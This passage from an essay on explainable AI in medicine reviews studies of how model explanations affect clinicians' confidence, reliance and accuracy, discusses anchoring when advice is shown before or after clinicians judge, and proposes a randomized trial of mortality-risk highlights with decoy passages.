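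Part of the benefit came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it right more often. In cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this comparison drops the cases where the advice mattered most. In a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, step-by-step reasoning still did better than the plain answer (p = 0.016). The format may therefore help somewhat, but the explanation itself contributed less than the full 12.2 points.

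### More confidence, same reliance

Explanations can make clinicians more confident in a decision without changing it. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example. It found that explanations raised clinicians' confidence but had no significant effect on how much they relied on the model. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated how far along pregnancies were from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images from the training data.

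Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model's estimate is 220 and she settles on 213, she has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, which is a weight of 0.65. The average weight was also 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate.

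| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

In the last column, only the change in confidence was statistically significant, and it was tiny. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a useful effect on reliance. The changes also varied widely between participants, which the averages don't show. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand predicted who would benefit.

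They counted reliance as appropriate when participants relied on a model estimate that was closer to the true gestational age than their own, or didn't rely on one that was further away. This works because each pregnancy has a true gestational age. If the same measure compared mortality risk estimates with whether each patient died or survived, it would count the higher estimate as closer to the truth for every patient who died.

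Two studies of melanoma diagnosis show that confidence and accuracy can also rise together. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists were more confident and trusted the system more when it explained its predictions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Accuracy rose for 34 of the dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

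Some trials measure only trust. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 356 clinicians on cancer treatment advice. Clinicians trusted a language model's recommendations more when software checked them claim by claim. Such checks might well help clinicians find errors, but a rise in trust doesn't show that they do. Trust would probably also have risen in the invented experiment, where clinicians followed both good and bad advice more often, by the same amount.

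### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how often the AI's advice was wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all of the advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians agree with the AI more often also made them more accurate. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, half of the AI predictions came from biased models, so agreeing more often helped much less. Neither proportion is likely to match that in a real hospital, so results need to be reported separately for right and wrong advice.

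The content of the explanation also matters. Step-by-step reasoning can remind a radiologist of a disease she hadn't considered, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A highlight only points to words already in the note. It can save a clinician time or show her a finding she missed, but it adds no medical knowledge, so Spitzer and colleagues' result is weak evidence that highlighting notes improves decisions.

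Studies can also overstate the benefit of an explanation when they compare explained predictions with no AI at all, because some of the benefit may come from the prediction itself. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study that measured the two separately. AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

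Two other reviews suggest that explanations have less consistent effects than the quality of the advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI and whether the AI was correct had the most consistent effects. Only five studies in that review measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together, so it is often unclear why a display helped or failed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. One of these varied whether the advice was correct and found that explanations helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice, but few experiments have shown this benefit.

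### Judging before looking

Clinicians who see the model's estimate first may anchor their own estimates to it. One remedy suggested in the *Nature Medicine* study, according to Zewe, is to have users commit to a diagnosis before the AI offers other possibilities.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to diagnose each image before seeing the AI's advice, or to see the advice first and reconsider after it disappeared. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if the advice came first. This measure is crude because each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. Final accuracy was about the same in either order for both physicians and laypeople.

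The study also reports that participants did worse when the AI was wrong if they saw its advice before making their own decision. If overall accuracy didn't change, seeing the advice first presumably helped when the AI was right. Deciding first may therefore make people less willing to follow any advice, without making them better at recognizing when it is bad.

Recording an answer first also does not protect clinicians from evidence that looks convincing. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all recorded their own answers before seeing CORA's, but they still abandoned most of their correct answers when a passage seemed to support the wrong one.

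Some evidence also favors giving advice first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and barely helped afterward. But oncologists in Parikh and colleagues' study and participants in Nicolson and colleagues' study substantially revised estimates they had already committed to after seeing advice, perhaps because a number is easier to adjust than a diagnosis.

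Whether clinicians should estimate a patient's mortality risk before or after seeing the model's estimate depends on the use. A triage list is meant to flag patients nobody is currently worried about, so doctors can't be expected to assess everyone before using it. The list could instead flag a patient for review without showing the percentage, then reveal the model's estimate and highlights once the clinician has chosen a rough range, such as "10% to 30%". A palliative care team considering one referral at a time could more easily make its own estimate first. Recording these first estimates would also let the hospital measure how staff respond to the model in routine use, which is a more certain benefit than any improvement in their decisions.

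### A trial for mortality highlights

A useful trial would test the one thing that highlights should add, which is showing whether an estimate depends on a fact the clinician knows to be wrong. Researchers could build it on the earlier example of "metastatic", writing the word into some real, de-identified notes and showing the clinician a benign biopsy result that the model hasn't received. The researchers would run the model with and without the false word and choose two kinds of case:

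| What raised the estimate | Estimate with "metastatic" | Estimate without it | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly "metastatic" | 42% | 21% | Lower the estimate |
| Mainly kidney failure | 42% | 41% | Leave it almost unchanged |

In both cases, the clinician sees an estimate of 42% and a benign biopsy. She can't tell from the number alone which response is right, but she could with faithful highlights. The researchers also don't have to judge a probability by one patient's outcome, because they can compare it with the model's own estimate without the false word. That estimate isn't the patient's true risk, so they should use a model that is well calibrated for patients of this kind.

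Each clinician would see one of three displays, assigned at random. The first would show only the estimate, and the second would add highlights that had passed removal tests on these notes. The third would instead add decoys, which are passages that an experienced clinician had picked as signs of serious illness without seeing the model's output. Decoys would look as sensible as real highlights but carry no information about the model. If they worked equally well, any benefit would come from pointing clinicians to important text, not from the highlights' faithfulness to the model. Decoys would be acceptable only in a simulation, where no patient's care depends on them.

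The main outcome would be how much more often clinicians lower the estimate in the first kind of case than in the second. If each clinician saw eight cases of each kind, detecting a 10-point improvement in that gap would take roughly 100 clinicians per display, or 300 in all, and more if each person's answers tend to resemble one another. Jabbour and colleagues recruited more than 300 online, but recruiting intensive care specialists in person would be harder. *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, a simulation study of a system that predicts bloodstream infections, enrolled 47 physicians from five hospitals in a month.

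Within each group, half of the clinicians could give their own estimate before seeing the model's, to test whether judging first helps. The cases should also include ordinary records with no false statements, so that participants don't learn to distrust every estimate. To predict the effect on a real unit, the researchers would need to know how often an outdated or false statement drives the model's estimate there. A hospital could find this out by auditing a sample of its notes.

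The trial should also record what each clinician would do next, such as reviewing the patient at once or referring her to palliative care, because the oncologists in Parikh and colleagues' study changed their estimates but not their recommendations. If highlights improved these choices in a simulation, a hospital could compare units that use highlights with units that show only the predicted risk. Assigning whole units would be better than assigning individual patients, because a doctor who has learned from one patient's highlights may read the next patient's note differently.
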